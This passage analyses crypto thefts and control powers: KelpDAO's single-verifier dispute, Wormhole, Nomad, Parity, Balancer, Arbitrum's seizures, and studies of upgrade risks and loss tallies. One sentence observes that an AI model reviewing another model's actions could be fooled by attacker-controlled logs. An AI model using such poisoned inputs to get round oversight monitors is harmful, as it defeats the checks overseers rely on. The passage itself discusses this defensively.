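CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026) examined further evidence that Kelp published in May. In one screenshot, which CoinDesk could not authenticate, a LayerZero employee wrote that there was "no problem on using defaults either". Kelp says that this default was a single verifier. LayerZero's quick-start guide and official example did show LayerZero Labs as the only required verifier. LayerZero responded that its defaults use several verifiers on almost all routes, and that where a template shows only one, it is a dummy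 that rejects every message until the developer chooses a real verifier. It added that Kelp had started with more than one verifier and then manually reduced the number. LayerZero Labs repeated this in its full report on May 18, which says that Kelp's owner account changed the requirement from two verifiers to one.

Between those two replies, LayerZero publicly apologized, saying "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, as The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reported. It admitted that it had not kept track of what its verifier was protecting. The company has since stopped acting as anyone's only verifier.

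Kelp's developer, Evercrest Technologies, sued LayerZero and its chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, in British Columbia in September 2026, according to *켈프다오, 2억9200만달러 rsETH 탈취 책임 물어 레이어제로·CEO 정식 소송* (채, 2026). Evercrest claims that LayerZero explicitly told it in March 2024 to use only LayerZero's verifier, and that LayerZero warned another customer, but not Kelp, about the risks of the default setup. Pellegrino called the suit baseless. By late September, no court had tested the claims and LayerZero had not filed a defence.

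The two sides' accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kelp may have manually reduced two verifiers to one because LayerZero told it to. That would fit LayerZero's description of the change and Evercrest's claim about the reason for it, although it would weaken Kelp's earlier argument that it had kept a default. LayerZero may also have sincerely recommended several verifiers but failed to persuade many customers. yyctrader reports that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active applications required only one verifier, another 45% required two, and around 5% required three or more. LayerZero can hardly treat each single-verifier application as an exception when they make up nearly half the total.

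Those figures also weaken LayerZero's argument that its design contained the damage. About 1,250 applications had the same weakness, and CoinDesk cites an estimate that assets worth more than $4.5 billion depended on single-verifier setups. It isn't clear how many of these applications the attackers could have robbed through the two altered servers. But an attacker who can deceive a verifier threatens every application that relies on it alone, so letting each customer choose its own setup does little to spread the risk if most choose the same one.

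Whoever wins, rsETH users were relying on a setting that few would have known to look for and on another company's server security.

In the same argument, researchers also said that tokens worth more than $3 billion had until recently depended on a default library, a contract that checks messages, which LayerZero Labs could replace instantly. Inabinet reports in *LayerZero Discourse Erupts in 'ETHSecurity Community' Telegram Channel* that a replacement could in theory have let forged messages through. LayerZero Labs says that nobody can modify a library once it is in place, but it also advises applications to fix their choice of library so that later changes to the defaults don't affect them. Both statements can be true because the default can be switched to a new library without modifying the old one, as with an upgradeable contract.

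The researchers also criticised LayerZero's multisig signers for using their signing keys for personal trades. LayerZero had admitted to one such trade about three and a half years earlier, according to The Block. Pellegrino said the other transactions were tests by signers who had since left.

### Wormhole and Nomad: no key and no deception

Two large thefts in 2022 needed neither a stolen key nor a deceived signer. One was from Wormhole, a bridge between Ethereum, Solana and other blockchains. The bridge was supposed to act on a message only after at least 13 of 19 organisations, called guardians, had signed it. Wormhole's contract on Solana consulted a system record to confirm that the signatures were valid, but it did not check that the record was genuine. In February 2022 an attacker supplied a fake record, created 120,000 tokens meant to represent ether on Ethereum, and exchanged most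 of them for real ether. The loss was about $320 million, which Wormhole's backer, the trading firm Jump Crypto, replaced the next day. The guardians could not have prevented the theft by protecting their keys better, because the attacker did not need their signatures.

Nomad's design required even less trust. Someone posted messages from one blockchain to another, and any watcher had about half an hour to object to a false one. In principle one honest watcher was enough, which is close to the "1 of N" arrangement that Buterin favours. But Nomad's developers could still upgrade the contracts, and during an upgrade in June 2022 they mistakenly set a starting value that made one contract treat any message as proven, even if nobody had posted it for the watchers to examine. On August 1 someone used this mistake to steal funds, and others copied the transaction and put in their own addresses.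 People using hundreds of accounts took about $190 million and later returned some of it.

Both cases are evidence against the idea that blockchains fail only because people keep some power over them. Replacing people with code exposes users to errors in the code, and anyone who finds an error in a public contract can exploit it. Nomad is a less clear example than Wormhole because an upgrade introduced the error. If nobody had been able to change the contract, that mistake would not have reached users.

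### Sorting the cases

| Case | Was a person deceived? | Was a signing key taken? | Was the contract code wrong? | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin | An employee, at the start | Yes, four; a leftover permission supplied the fifth signature | No | Over $600 million |
| Multichain | Unknown | Someone gained or used control of the servers that held the key | No | $125 million |
| Bybit | The signers | No | No | $1.5 billion |
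| Drift | Two signers | Probably not | No | $285 million |
| KelpDAO | A developer, at the start | No | No | $292 million |
| Wormhole | No | No | Yes | $320 million |
| Nomad | No | No | Yes | $190 million |

In the first five cases, someone gained control of whatever produced the approvals, and the contracts released the money because those approvals met their rules. These cases support the view that trustless systems relocated risk. At Ronin and Multichain, the safeguard was weaker than it looked because one company or one person controlled most or all of it.

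Bybit and Drift also support that view, but they show human gatekeepers failing too. The signers had the authority to refuse and every reason to be careful, yet they approved the thefts. Requiring more human approval would not obviously prevent such cases unless the approvers can see what they are approving.

KelpDAO fits the three categories badly. The attackers deceived a developer to get inside, but an automated check, rather than a person, approved the withdrawal. The check worked as designed on false data that the attackers gave it. An AI model that reviews another model's actions could fail in the same way if an attacker controlled the files or logs it reads, even if its judgement were excellent and nobody could alter its instructions. A human reviewer reading the same logs might do no better. But the automated verifier removed the chance that somebody would find a request for $292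 million odd enough to check another source before signing.

### What case reports leave out

All seven reports concern systems that failed, so they don't show how often systems with the same weaknesses fail. A bridge that guards its keys well for ten years produces no incident report, and neither does an attacker who gives up because a council member refuses to sign. Perhaps most multisigs with a threshold of two out of five are never robbed. Roughly 1,250 LayerZero applications shared KelpDAO's weakness, a single verifier, but LayerZero says that only one application lost money in the attack. That doesn't make the others safe, because the thieves presumably picked a rich target and had limited time.

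A comparison with human gatekeepers is also missing. To tell whether removing people made these systems safer, we would need to know how much comparable systems with more human approval lost over the same period, including small frauds and mistakes that never make the news. Losses per dollar held would be a better measure than the size of the largest thefts.

Case reports are more reliable about how a failure happened than about how likely it was, but even there the authors often have something at stake. Kelp and LayerZero are opponents in a lawsuit, and LayerZero's public position changed considerably in three weeks. Blockchain records can settle some questions, such as which signatures a contract accepted and when, but not what a LayerZero employee told Kelp in 2024 or what two members of Drift's council thought they were signing.

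## Systems nobody could change, and rescues by people who could

At Drift, the thieves used a power that five people held, and at Nomad an upgrade introduced the fatal error. A designer could avoid both problems by giving nobody the power to change the contracts. They would then run as written for as long as the blockchain does, and there would be no administrator for a thief to deceive. Several large systems have worked this way, wholly or in part, with very mixed results.

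### Parity's missing library

Parity, a company that made Ethereum software, offered a multisig wallet. Most of the wallet's code sat in one shared contract, called a library. Each customer's wallet was a small contract that forwarded calls to the library, much as an upgradeable proxy does. But Parity had written the library's address permanently into every wallet, so nobody could point a wallet to new code.

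The library still contained two functions meant for ordinary wallets. One set the owner, and the other let the owner destroy the contract. Parity had never run the first function on the library itself, so the library had no owner and anyone could claim it. On November 6, 2017, a user named devops199 claimed the library and then destroyed it. "I accidentally killed it," they wrote on GitHub, under the title *anyone can kill your contract*. In a report quoted by Sophos, Parity counted 587 blocked wallets holding 513,774.16 ether. OpenZeppelin's *Parity Wallet Hack Reloaded* gave an early estimate of the value, about $150 million.

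The customers' wallets no longer had any code for sending payments. Nobody had taken the money, and the customers still had their keys and could see their balances.

Parity could have prevented the accident in August with one transaction. A GitHub user pointed out the problem that month and advised Parity to claim the library, according to *When Smart Contracts Are Outsmarted*, by the law firm Proskauer. Parity took this for a suggested improvement and left it for a later update. After November 6, only a change to the rules of Ethereum itself could bring the library back, and proposals for such a change failed because Ethereum's users could not agree.

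OpenZeppelin argued that an upgrade mechanism could have saved the wallets. The company makes tools for upgradeable contracts, so it isn't neutral, but the point seems right. Someone with upgrade power could have directed all 587 wallets to a fresh copy of the library, though the same power would have let that person steal all the ether by directing the wallets to a malicious copy.

Parity is an imperfect test of code that nobody can change, though, because its library contained a dangerous power that the company had left available to the first person who called the function.

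### Balancer's expired pause

Balancer, an exchange where users trade against pools of tokens that other users have deposited, tried a compromise. Nobody could change the pools in its second version, but Balancer could pause a pool until a limited period after launch had ended. Letting that power expire makes sense if a pool that has survived for years is unlikely to contain a serious error, because the pause key would by then be more of a risk than a protection.

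On November 3, 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in how some of the pools rounded numbers and took more than $100 million across nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025) reports a loss of over $120 million and quotes Balancer's explanation that many of the pools were years old and "outside the pause window".

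The attack hit Balancer's Composable Stable pools, which had been released in several generations. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that emergency controls run by a monitoring company triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and that a minute later every sixth-generation pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. The period in which Balancer could pause the fifth-generation pools had expired. Those pools were still handling millions of dollars in trades, and Balancer's staff could not stop the attackers from exploiting them one by one.

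In August 2023, Balancer disclosed a critical flaw in some of its pools and urged users to withdraw. An attacker struck about a week later, and Balancer could not pause the affected pools that time either, according to The Block's *Balancer confirms exploit after previous warning of a vulnerability* (2023). Users can still withdraw from a contract that nobody can repair, but they have to hear the warning and act on it, and attackers learn where to look from the same warning.

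The validators of Berachain, one of the nine blockchains, did find a way to intervene in 2025. About two hours into the attack, they halted the whole chain. They had no power over the exchange's contracts, but they controlled the computers that ran them. The halt also stopped everyone else who was using Berachain.

### Fixed contracts that have held up

The best-known evidence in favor of systems nobody can change comes from Uniswap, one of the largest exchanges of this kind. Nobody can replace or pause the core contracts of its second and third versions, which launched in 2020 and 2021. By the end of 2024, they had handled well over a trillion dollars in trades with no publicly known theft through an error in their core code.

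The second version shows how little such a contract may need to do. If a pool holds *x* units of one token and *y* of another, a trade must not reduce the product

*x* · *y* = *k*.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ether and 300,000 digital dollars, so *k* is 30 million. A buyer who takes out one ether leaves 99, and the pool must now hold 30,000,000 / 99 ≈ 303,030 dollars, so the buyer pays about 3,030 dollars plus a 0.3% fee. Each purchase raises the price without anyone having to set it.

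Even here, holders of Uniswap's token kept a small power, because they can vote to divert part of the trading fee. In the second version, that part is exactly one sixth of the fee, or 0.05% of each trade. Thieves who gained control of the vote could collect that money, but they couldn't take the deposits.

Auditors knew about a weakness in Uniswap's first version, but nobody could patch the contract. In April 2020 someone exploited the weakness to steal roughly $300,000 from one of its pools, using a token that let a buyer interrupt a trade and start another before the pool had updated its balances. The second version, released the next month, blocked this attack, but users had to move their deposits to it themselves. Fixed rules also don't protect users from deception. In 2022 a fake giveaway tricked depositors in the third version into signing away about $8 million. The contracts accepted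 the signatures as valid, and nobody could reverse the transfers.

Simplicity probably explains some of the difference between Uniswap's second version and Balancer. Balancer's stable pools needed more complicated arithmetic, and Trail of Bits concludes that the usual rule of rounding in the exchange's favour is no longer enough to catch every unusual case. It also says that attackers are hunting for obscure errors like this as the easy targets run out. A long record should be treated with caution as proof of safety, because Balancer's pools had also passed several audits and run for years before someone emptied them. Uniswap is famous partly because it survived, so it is no better a guide to the average fixed contract than Parity is.

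### The DAO and Oasis

People have sometimes reversed what a smart contract did even on Ethereum, where nobody can edit a contract's code. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract, and in 2016 it held roughly a seventh of all ether. That June, an attacker used a bug to drain about $50 million. The fund's rules required the attacker to wait several weeks before spending the money, which gave everyone else time to debate what to do.

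Ethereum's core developers, led by Buterin, then released new software that moved the ether to a contract from which the investors could withdraw it. Most of the network adopted the change. Ferreira calls this the clearest refutation of the idea that blockchain records can't change. But the developers could not impose the change, because each operator had to choose whether to install the software. Some refused, and they kept running a version of the chain where the theft was never reversed. That chain, Ethereum Classic, still exists.

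Parity's customers later asked for a similar rescue and didn't get one. They held about half a percent of all ether, so far fewer people had money at stake, and an earlier dispute had already split the chain. When a rescue requires everyone's agreement, it may go mainly to people whose losses are large enough for the whole community to care about.

Oasis ran a service for managing crypto loans, and the Wormhole thief had used its automation contract to protect some of the stolen coins against a fall in prices. In February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to help recover them. *On Trusting Trustlessness* (2023), on DSHR's Blog, draws on the writer Molly White's account to describe how Oasis did this. Oasis added a new signer to its multisig, almost certainly a wallet belonging to Jump Crypto, which had covered Wormhole's loss. Changing the automation contract took only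 four signatures. The signers upgraded it to hand over control of the thief's vault, and Jump recovered about $140 million.

The multisig had twelve members, but White thought they were probably all employees of the company behind Oasis, in which case a single court order could reach them all. Few people would object to that order, since its target was a thief. But White points out that most victims cannot afford to seek a court order, and that a less scrupulous government could put the same pressure on the signers.

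DSHR's Blog concludes that both designs require trust. Users of a fixed contract trust its developers to have written perfect code, and users of an upgradeable one trust whoever holds the keys. That is true, but it treats two different risks as equal. Users can limit the risk of faulty code by choosing short, old, well-studied code, but the risk from keyholders depends on people whom users may never be able to identify.

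### Kelp's pause and Aave's freezes

Speed mattered more after the KelpDAO theft. A forged message released 116,500 rsETH from escrow at 17:35 UTC on April 18, 2026, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026). At 18:21, 46 minutes later, the multisig that held Kelp's emergency power paused its main contracts. The attackers tried to push through another forged message, for 40,000 rsETH, at 18:26 and 18:28, and the paused contracts rejected it.

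Kelp therefore paused its contracts five minutes before the second attempted theft. The Block values the tokens targeted in that attempt at roughly $100 million, while BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) puts them at about $95 million. If nobody had been able to pause the contracts, or if a pause had required a day's notice, the attackers would almost certainly have taken the tokens.

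By then the thieves were using the first batch as collateral at Aave. Within hours, Aave's Protocol Guardian, which can freeze markets without a vote, stopped new deposits of rsETH and new loans against rsETH. On April 20 it also froze the markets for wrapped ether, a token form of ether, on five blockchains.

The second freeze affected many people unconnected to the theft. As BlockSec explains, the thieves had borrowed so much wrapped ether that the affected pools had none left. Depositors could not withdraw, and Aave's usual defence against bad loans, selling the borrower's collateral, stopped working. Anyone else who held rsETH could have used it to empty the remaining pools. The five markets had held about $6.7 billion before the attack, and the thieves had never used Aave on three of the five blockchains. By April 22 Aave had reopened only the largest market.

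BlockSec thinks Aave had no alternative to the freeze, but lists locked withdrawals among its drawbacks. BlockSec also explains, however, that empty pools were already preventing withdrawals in the markets the thieves had drained. The freeze more clearly burdened users on the other three blockchains, where it was a precaution.

Aave's governance had also made the damage worse beforehand by letting people borrow up to 93 cents for every dollar of rsETH. A competitor, Spark, allowed 72 cents, and at that limit the thieves could have borrowed nearly a quarter less against the same deposit. Aave had raised its limit from 92.5 cents in January. The increase was tiny, but it shows people using their power over the settings to loosen a safeguard when nothing seemed wrong.

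### How Arbitrum moved the thieves' ether

Some of the borrowed ether was on Arbitrum, a blockchain that relies on Ethereum for its security and processes transactions more cheaply. Arbitrum's rules give emergency powers to a twelve-member Security Council, which can use them if nine members sign. About 58 hours after the theft, the Council took 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of an address whose private key only the thieves had.

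It did so through the inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. Normally the inbox records who sent each message, so nobody can pose as somebody else. The explanations by BlockSec and in the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) fit together like this:

1. Arbitrum contributors prepared a single Ethereum transaction containing all the changes. Council members verified and signed it.
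2. The transaction upgraded the inbox, adding a function that let the caller name any address as the sender of a message.
3. The transaction called this function and named the thieves' address. The message ordered a transfer of 30,766 ether to a holding address.
4. Arbitrum accepts this kind of message from the inbox without checking a signature, so it carried out the transfer as though the thieves had ordered it.
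5. The same Ethereum transaction also put the inbox's original code back. The steps on Ethereum were "atomic", which means that either all of them took effect or none did, so the new function could not stay behind by accident.

The ether at the holding address can move only if Arbitrum's governance approves. No other user lost anything, and the inbox was the same afterward as before.

The Council did it again in October 2026, after thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the Council used the same method to seize 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. According to the report, the method leaves little trace. Someone who looks up the inbox's current code afterward finds the usual address. To find evidence of the change, an observer must have collected the notices that the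 contracts issued during the upgrade, or know to search for them.

### Arguments for and against the power

BlockSec calls the April transfer the right decision by most reasonable assessments. It also points out that the Council could have used the same method to move any asset at any address on Arbitrum. Nothing in the code restricts the method to thieves' addresses, so only the Council's judgement and Arbitrum's governance rules protect innocent users.

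Arbitrum would find it hard to give up the Council's ability to seize money, because that ability comes from the power to upgrade contracts, which the Council also needs for repairs. In May 2026, for instance, the Arbitrum Foundation reported that the Council had fixed a flaw in the timelock contract that Arbitrum's governance uses. The flaw involved a function for giving up the right to propose changes, a right that the Arbitrum bridge holds. No funds were at risk, but if the bridge had lost that right, voters might have been unable to carry out their decisions, a milder version of what happened to Parity's customers.

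The amounts involved also support the case for intervention. Torpey (2026) reports in *Masks Off* that after the Binance theft, companies and blockchains froze roughly $3 billion, almost half of what the thieves had taken. Most of the frozen money was in digital dollars whose issuers, Tether and Circle, can freeze any holder's balance. The thieves would probably have kept far more if every coin had worked like Bitcoin, which has no issuer who can freeze balances.

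Critics object that the people who hold these powers decide for themselves when to use them. Earlier in 2026, Circle's chief executive said the company would not freeze coins without a court order or direction from law enforcement, but after the Binance theft it acted within about an hour. Amanda Fischer, a former chief of staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, complained that issuers freeze coins when it suits them. On Arbitrum's forum, several people who supported the April transfer asked the Council to publish criteria for the next one. One wrote that users had been lucky that the Council's intentions were honest, and that governance should not depend on luck.

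When someone can move a thief's coins, other claimants also have a reason to ask a court to redirect them. In May, Arbitrum's token holders voted 90.96% in favor of releasing the April ether to a fund for victims of the KelpDAO theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). But lawyers for people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea had already served a restraining notice. They argued that if North Korean hackers stole the ether, it was now North Korean property and their clients could collect it. The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* reports that a judge let the vote go ahead without deciding who would get the money. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) says that even if the vote to release Binance's assets succeeds, the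 release must wait at least 18 days and comply with any legal restraints.

The Council's two seizures in 2026 secured about $100 million. If a malicious or deceived Council could cost users $10 billion, a figure chosen only for illustration, the seizures alone would justify the power only if it added less than roughly one percentage point to the yearly chance of such a loss. The chance of someone stealing nine keys separately would be far lower than that. But the members all approve a transaction that somebody else prepares, as Bybit's signers did, so one deception could fool many of them, and a government might be able to pressure many of them together. The benefit is also uncertain, because 2026 was an exceptional year for thefts and the victims may not receive all of the $100 million.

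Much of the danger comes from the power to move assets. Kelp's emergency multisig blocked about $95 million by pausing contracts, more than the Arbitrum Council seized that week. Thieves who stole a key that could only pause contracts could lock users out of their money for a while, but couldn't take it.

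## Counts of hidden control and of losses

Researchers have counted how many smart contracts let somebody change the rules or move users' money, how often users could have found out, and how much thieves have taken.

### Upgrades that public explorers miss

Wang and colleagues searched the history of Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar blockchain, for contracts whose code had changed. They worked in three steps:

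1. They looked through past transactions for contracts that had used *delegatecall* to run code from more than one other contract.
2. They analysed each contract to see where it got the other contract's address. They kept it only if it read the address from its own storage, since nobody can change an address that is fixed in the code.
3. They followed that storage entry through time and recorded an upgrade whenever the address changed.

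The search found 830,387 upgradeable contracts, of which 83,085 had changed. Etherscan and BscScan, the public websites where users typically look up contracts, did not identify 64,273 (77%) of the changed contracts as upgraded. These explorers mainly check for common proxy designs, but only 30% of the changed contracts followed the formal proxy standards. For another 319 contracts, the explorer displayed the wrong code.

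Of 42,057 contracts built to the ERC 1967 standard, 19,619 had nothing in the place reserved for the administrator's address. Wang and colleagues think this often happens because developers let the contract's ordinary owner carry out upgrades. Someone can still change such a contract, but a user who looks in the standard place won't learn who.

The 77% figure probably overstates how many separate projects have upgrades that users can't see, because many contracts are near copies, such as wallets from the same provider. On Ethereum, 55,579 of the changed contracts shared 750 upgrade histories. A wallet's user may also control its upgrades, and then the power isn't hidden from the person at risk. But as with a beacon, one bad version of shared code can affect thousands of wallets.

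Estimates of how often developers use the power also vary widely. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that only 583 of 32,186 Ethereum proxies, or 1.8%, had ever changed their code, compared with 10% of the upgradeable contracts in Wang's study. Liu's team considered only proxies with published code and a standard function that reports the current logic contract. Wang's team included unusual designs, but first discarded contracts that had only called one other contract, which would remove most proxies whose code never changed. Neither percentage is a good measure of the danger, because a thief can use an upgrade key that its owner has never used.

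### What upgrades have cost

Wang and colleagues also collected 37 security incidents involving upgrades, with over $400 million at stake. In 14 of them, which cost $115 million, somebody introduced malicious code, usually after stealing a private key. The other 23 were mostly mistakes. SafeMoon, for example, lost about $8 million after an upgrade with a misplaced exclamation mark. The mark means "not" in the contract's language, so the new code let every account create tokens except the authorized ones.

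The total includes $110 million that an upgrade at Aave froze for only a week. It also includes $155 million from Parity's missing library, even though nobody could upgrade the wallets that depended on it. Without those two cases, the losses come to roughly $200 million, and malicious code accounts for more than half of that.

Upgrades can also prevent losses. Liu and colleagues examined 42 contracts exploited in 27 earlier attacks and found that developers could easily have patched 15 of them with an upgrade, had they known about the flaw. But an upgrade can also introduce a new flaw. In April 2024, Pike Finance upgraded its contract after a theft of about $300,000. The new version stored its data in a different order, which made the contract behave as though nobody had set it up. Another attacker took control of it and stole $1.6 million.

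### Owners with too much power

An owner can have dangerous powers even if nobody can upgrade the contract. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts*, used developers' forum posts and audit reports to define six "centralization defects". Four are powers held by a single key: creating unlimited tokens, changing critical settings, replacing a proxy's logic contract, and destroying the contract. The other two are management powers without a timelock and reliance on a single outside contract for information such as a price.

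The team's software, CDRipper, reads a contract's source code and maps which instructions run only after a check on the caller's identity, a multisig approval or a delay. It then looks for sensitive operations that lack the appropriate protection. Lin and colleagues ran it on 244,424 Ethereum contracts, after removing duplicates and contracts with fewer than two transactions. It flagged 82,446 (33.7%).

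| Defect | Share of contracts |
|---|---|
| Management powers without a timelock | 30.3% |
| One key can change critical settings | 30.3% |
| One key can create tokens | 2.4% |
| One key can replace a proxy's logic contract | 1.4% |
| Reliance on one outside contract | 1.0% |
| One key can destroy the contract | 0.6% |

The most common powers are not always the most dangerous, but even the power to set a transfer fee can let an owner raise it to 100% and collect every payment that users send each other.

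When the researchers checked samples by hand, about 94% of the reported defects were real. They also checked 96 contracts that CDRipper had passed and found defects in 14. Applying both error rates to the whole collection suggests that around 40% of the contracts have defects, though 96 is a small sample.

Source code doesn't show who owns an address, so the "single key" might really be a multisig. Lin and colleagues therefore searched transaction records for cases where developers had handed control to a separate multisig or timelock contract. They found this in fewer than 2% of the flagged contracts for each defect they checked. Some owners may still have split a key between several servers, which the blockchain would not show. The study also counts every contract equally, regardless of its balance, so it measures how common these powers are but not how much money depends on them.

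### Bridge thefts by cause

*Lessons Not Learned* (Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand, 2026) lists 72 attacks and near misses at bridges from June 2021 to July 2026, with reported losses of $3.52 billion. It classifies an incident as a code bug if the bridge's code didn't do what its developers intended, as at Wormhole, and as a failure of "security posture" if the code worked as intended, as at Ronin. Security posture covers how people set up the keys, signers, data sources and limits.

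| Cause | Incidents | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| Code bug | 43 | $1,933 million |
| Attackers controlled enough signing keys to approve a withdrawal | 11 | $1,095 million |
| Attackers gave the verifiers a false event | 7 | $318 million |
| Somebody stole or misused an administrator's key | 10 | $176 million |
| Attackers hijacked the website | 1 | $0.2 million |

Code bugs caused 55% of the losses over the whole period. Since 2023, however, posture failures have caused 88% of the losses, though they were only 20 of the 45 incidents. The share is still 82% without KelpDAO, and 75% after subtracting money that victims recovered.

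Much of this control was visible, but few people looked for it. In 21 of the 29 posture failures, the weakness could be seen in blockchain records before the attack, and those 21 cases account for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost. However, the researchers designed their checks with hindsight, around the same thefts. Their list, like the case reports, leaves out bridges that nobody attacked.

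The other eight weaknesses were outside the blockchain. Five were in the software that passes messages between chains, two involved one operator keeping the signing keys in one place, and one involved a website. When the team showed operators of working bridges its findings about their systems, the most common objection was that what looked like a single key was really divided among several holders. As at Multichain, users cannot verify this.

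Older academic surveys also distinguish stolen keys from faulty code. *SoK: A Review of Cross-Chain Bridge Hacks in 2023* (2025) reports that thieves took $100 million from Harmony's Horizon bridge in June 2022 after obtaining two of its five keys, although no single machine could read more than one key. *SoK: Security of Cross-chain Bridges* (2023) lists smaller thefts, including about $2 million from QAN and $1.2 million from Rubic, each through one private key.

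### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Security companies publish broader tallies that include thefts from exchanges and individuals' wallets. Garcia (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted more than $3.4 billion in thefts for 2025. Hacken's *2025 Yearly Security Report* gives about $4 billion. Chainalysis attributes 59% of its total to North Korea, and Hacken attributes 52%. Both shares come to roughly $2 billion, so the totals differ mostly because of the other thefts.

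Hacken also divides losses by cause. These figures come from Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) and its report on the previous quarter:

| Quarter | Total | Code flaws | Access control and operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | $1,030 million | $263 million (26%) | $291 million (28%) |
| Q1 2026 | $483 million | $86 million (18%) | $72 million (15%) |
| Q2 2026 | $764 million | $88 million (11%) | $675 million (88%) |

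The last column covers compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. Its share rose from 15% to 88% in one quarter, mainly because of the Drift and KelpDAO thefts. Without those two, it would have been 52%, with code flaws at 47%. In the first quarter of 2026, thieves tricked one person out of $282 million, more than half of that quarter's total.

The share of incidents caused by code flaws is more stable. Code flaws caused 44 of the 67 incidents (66%) that Hacken counted in the second quarter. CertiK (2026), another security company, attributes 204 of 344 incidents (59%) in the first half of the year to code, and the share in Ahmadvand's list of bridge attacks is 60%. Code flaws therefore seem to cause most incidents, while failures of keys and infrastructure cause many of the most expensive ones. In Hacken's second-quarter data, the average loss was about $2 million for a code flaw and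 $32 million for an access or operational failure. Without Drift and KelpDAO, the average for access and operational failures was $5 million.

That pattern fits the idea that trustless systems concentrate risk in a few control points. But it could also arise because large projects can afford to fix their code, so skilled thieves attack the people and servers around it instead. dev.ua reports a count of 245 attacked projects that gives some support to the second explanation. Independent auditors had examined 147 of the projects, which accounted for over 88% of the stolen money. But only about 11% of the attacks on those 147 exploited a flaw in something the auditors had checked.

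The main causes of losses changed again later in 2026. Hacken counted $1.18 billion in third-quarter losses and listed "supply chain" (attacks through suppliers and outside tools) first among the main drivers, ahead of smart contracts and keys. CertiK counted $268.2 million in losses for November, including $207.6 million from 11 wallet breaches, according to *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026).

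### Why the tallies disagree

Companies put the same theft in different categories. CertiK counts the KelpDAO and Drift thefts as "wallet compromise", according to The Defiant (2026), although the KelpDAO thieves never obtained the verifier's signing keys. CertiK puts losses from wallet compromise at just over $444 million for the half-year, but Hacken's figures for those two thefts alone total $577 million. CertiK must have valued the two thefts lower or counted part of the loss in another category.

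Hacken isn't entirely consistent either. Its first-quarter report describes the theft from Resolv Labs as a key compromise but also lists it among smart contract incidents at audited projects. In the second quarter, it put the $6.7 million theft from TrustedVolumes under access control because nothing checked who could become a signer. Ahmadvand and colleagues would probably call that a code bug if the contract was supposed to make the check.

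Even the size of a single theft can be uncertain. *SoK: Security of Cross-chain Bridges* gives Multichain's loss as $231 million, nearly twice the usual estimate. Companies also differ on which incidents to include. One tally for the third quarter of 2026 lists 268 incidents to Hacken's 107, but its total loss of $1.28 billion is only slightly higher than Hacken's, according to EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026). The extra incidents presumably involved small losses.

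A few huge thefts can greatly change total losses while barely changing the number of incidents. The security company PeckShield estimated losses of $8.6 billion from January to October 2026, before subtracting frozen and returned money. According to InternetUA's *Збитки від хакерських атак у жовтні сягнули $6,48 млрд* (2026), ten thefts made up 92.3% of that amount. Binance lost about $6.3 billion, so a count ending two days before the end of October would have totaled around $2.3 billion.

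Most importantly, the totals combine losses from trustless systems with losses from businesses that openly hold customers' money. Binance and another exchange, Bitget, account for about 78% of PeckShield's total. A theft from an exchange shows the risk of trusting a company with coins, so it is poor evidence that trustless systems have failed. Hacken reports separate figures for decentralised finance (DeFi), the financial services that run on smart contracts. DeFi lost about $647 million in 2025, or 16% of all losses that year, but $751 million in the second quarter of 2026, or 98% of that quarter's losses.

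Most of the companies that publish these tallies also sell security services. CertiK audits smart contracts, and Hacken calls itself a "Blockchain Security & Compliance Partner". They benefit if readers think the danger is large and growing. It is less clear that they benefit from blaming keys rather than code, since a company that mainly sells code audits would have a reason to blame code. Ahmadvand and colleagues work for the Monad Foundation, which supports a blockchain, and have built software to check bridges for the weaknesses they describe. The academic studies of upgrades and owner powers don't have the same commercial interest, but they count contracts rather than losses across the whole industry.

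### The missing rate

None of these tallies gives a rate of loss per dollar held:

annual loss rate = money lost in a year / average amount held during that year.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that DeFi holds $100 billion and loses $650 million in a year, while exchanges hold $1 trillion and lose $3 billion. Exchanges lose almost five times as much, but their loss rate is 0.3% and DeFi's is 0.65%, so a dollar in DeFi is about twice as likely to be stolen. If DeFi held $400 billion instead, its rate would be about 0.16%, and a dollar on an exchange would be more likely to be stolen. We can't tell from total losses alone which case is closer to the truth.

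A fair comparison would also include conventional custody, such as banks and brokers, and would count what customers lose after any refund. Bitget covered its customers' losses from a protection fund, and Binance drew on its reserves to cover the October theft. Customers of an exchange may therefore lose little in a theft that adds billions to the annual total, while users of a contract with no company behind it may have to bear a much smaller theft themselves.

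## Experiments comparing people and automated checks as approvers

An experimenter can compare people with automated checks by giving both the same dangerous command and recording whether each stops it. Counts of thefts don't allow this comparison, because they don't show how a person would have done in place of the automated check that failed. Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2026 with more than a thousand participants, and it is the strongest evidence so far that automation reduces risk.

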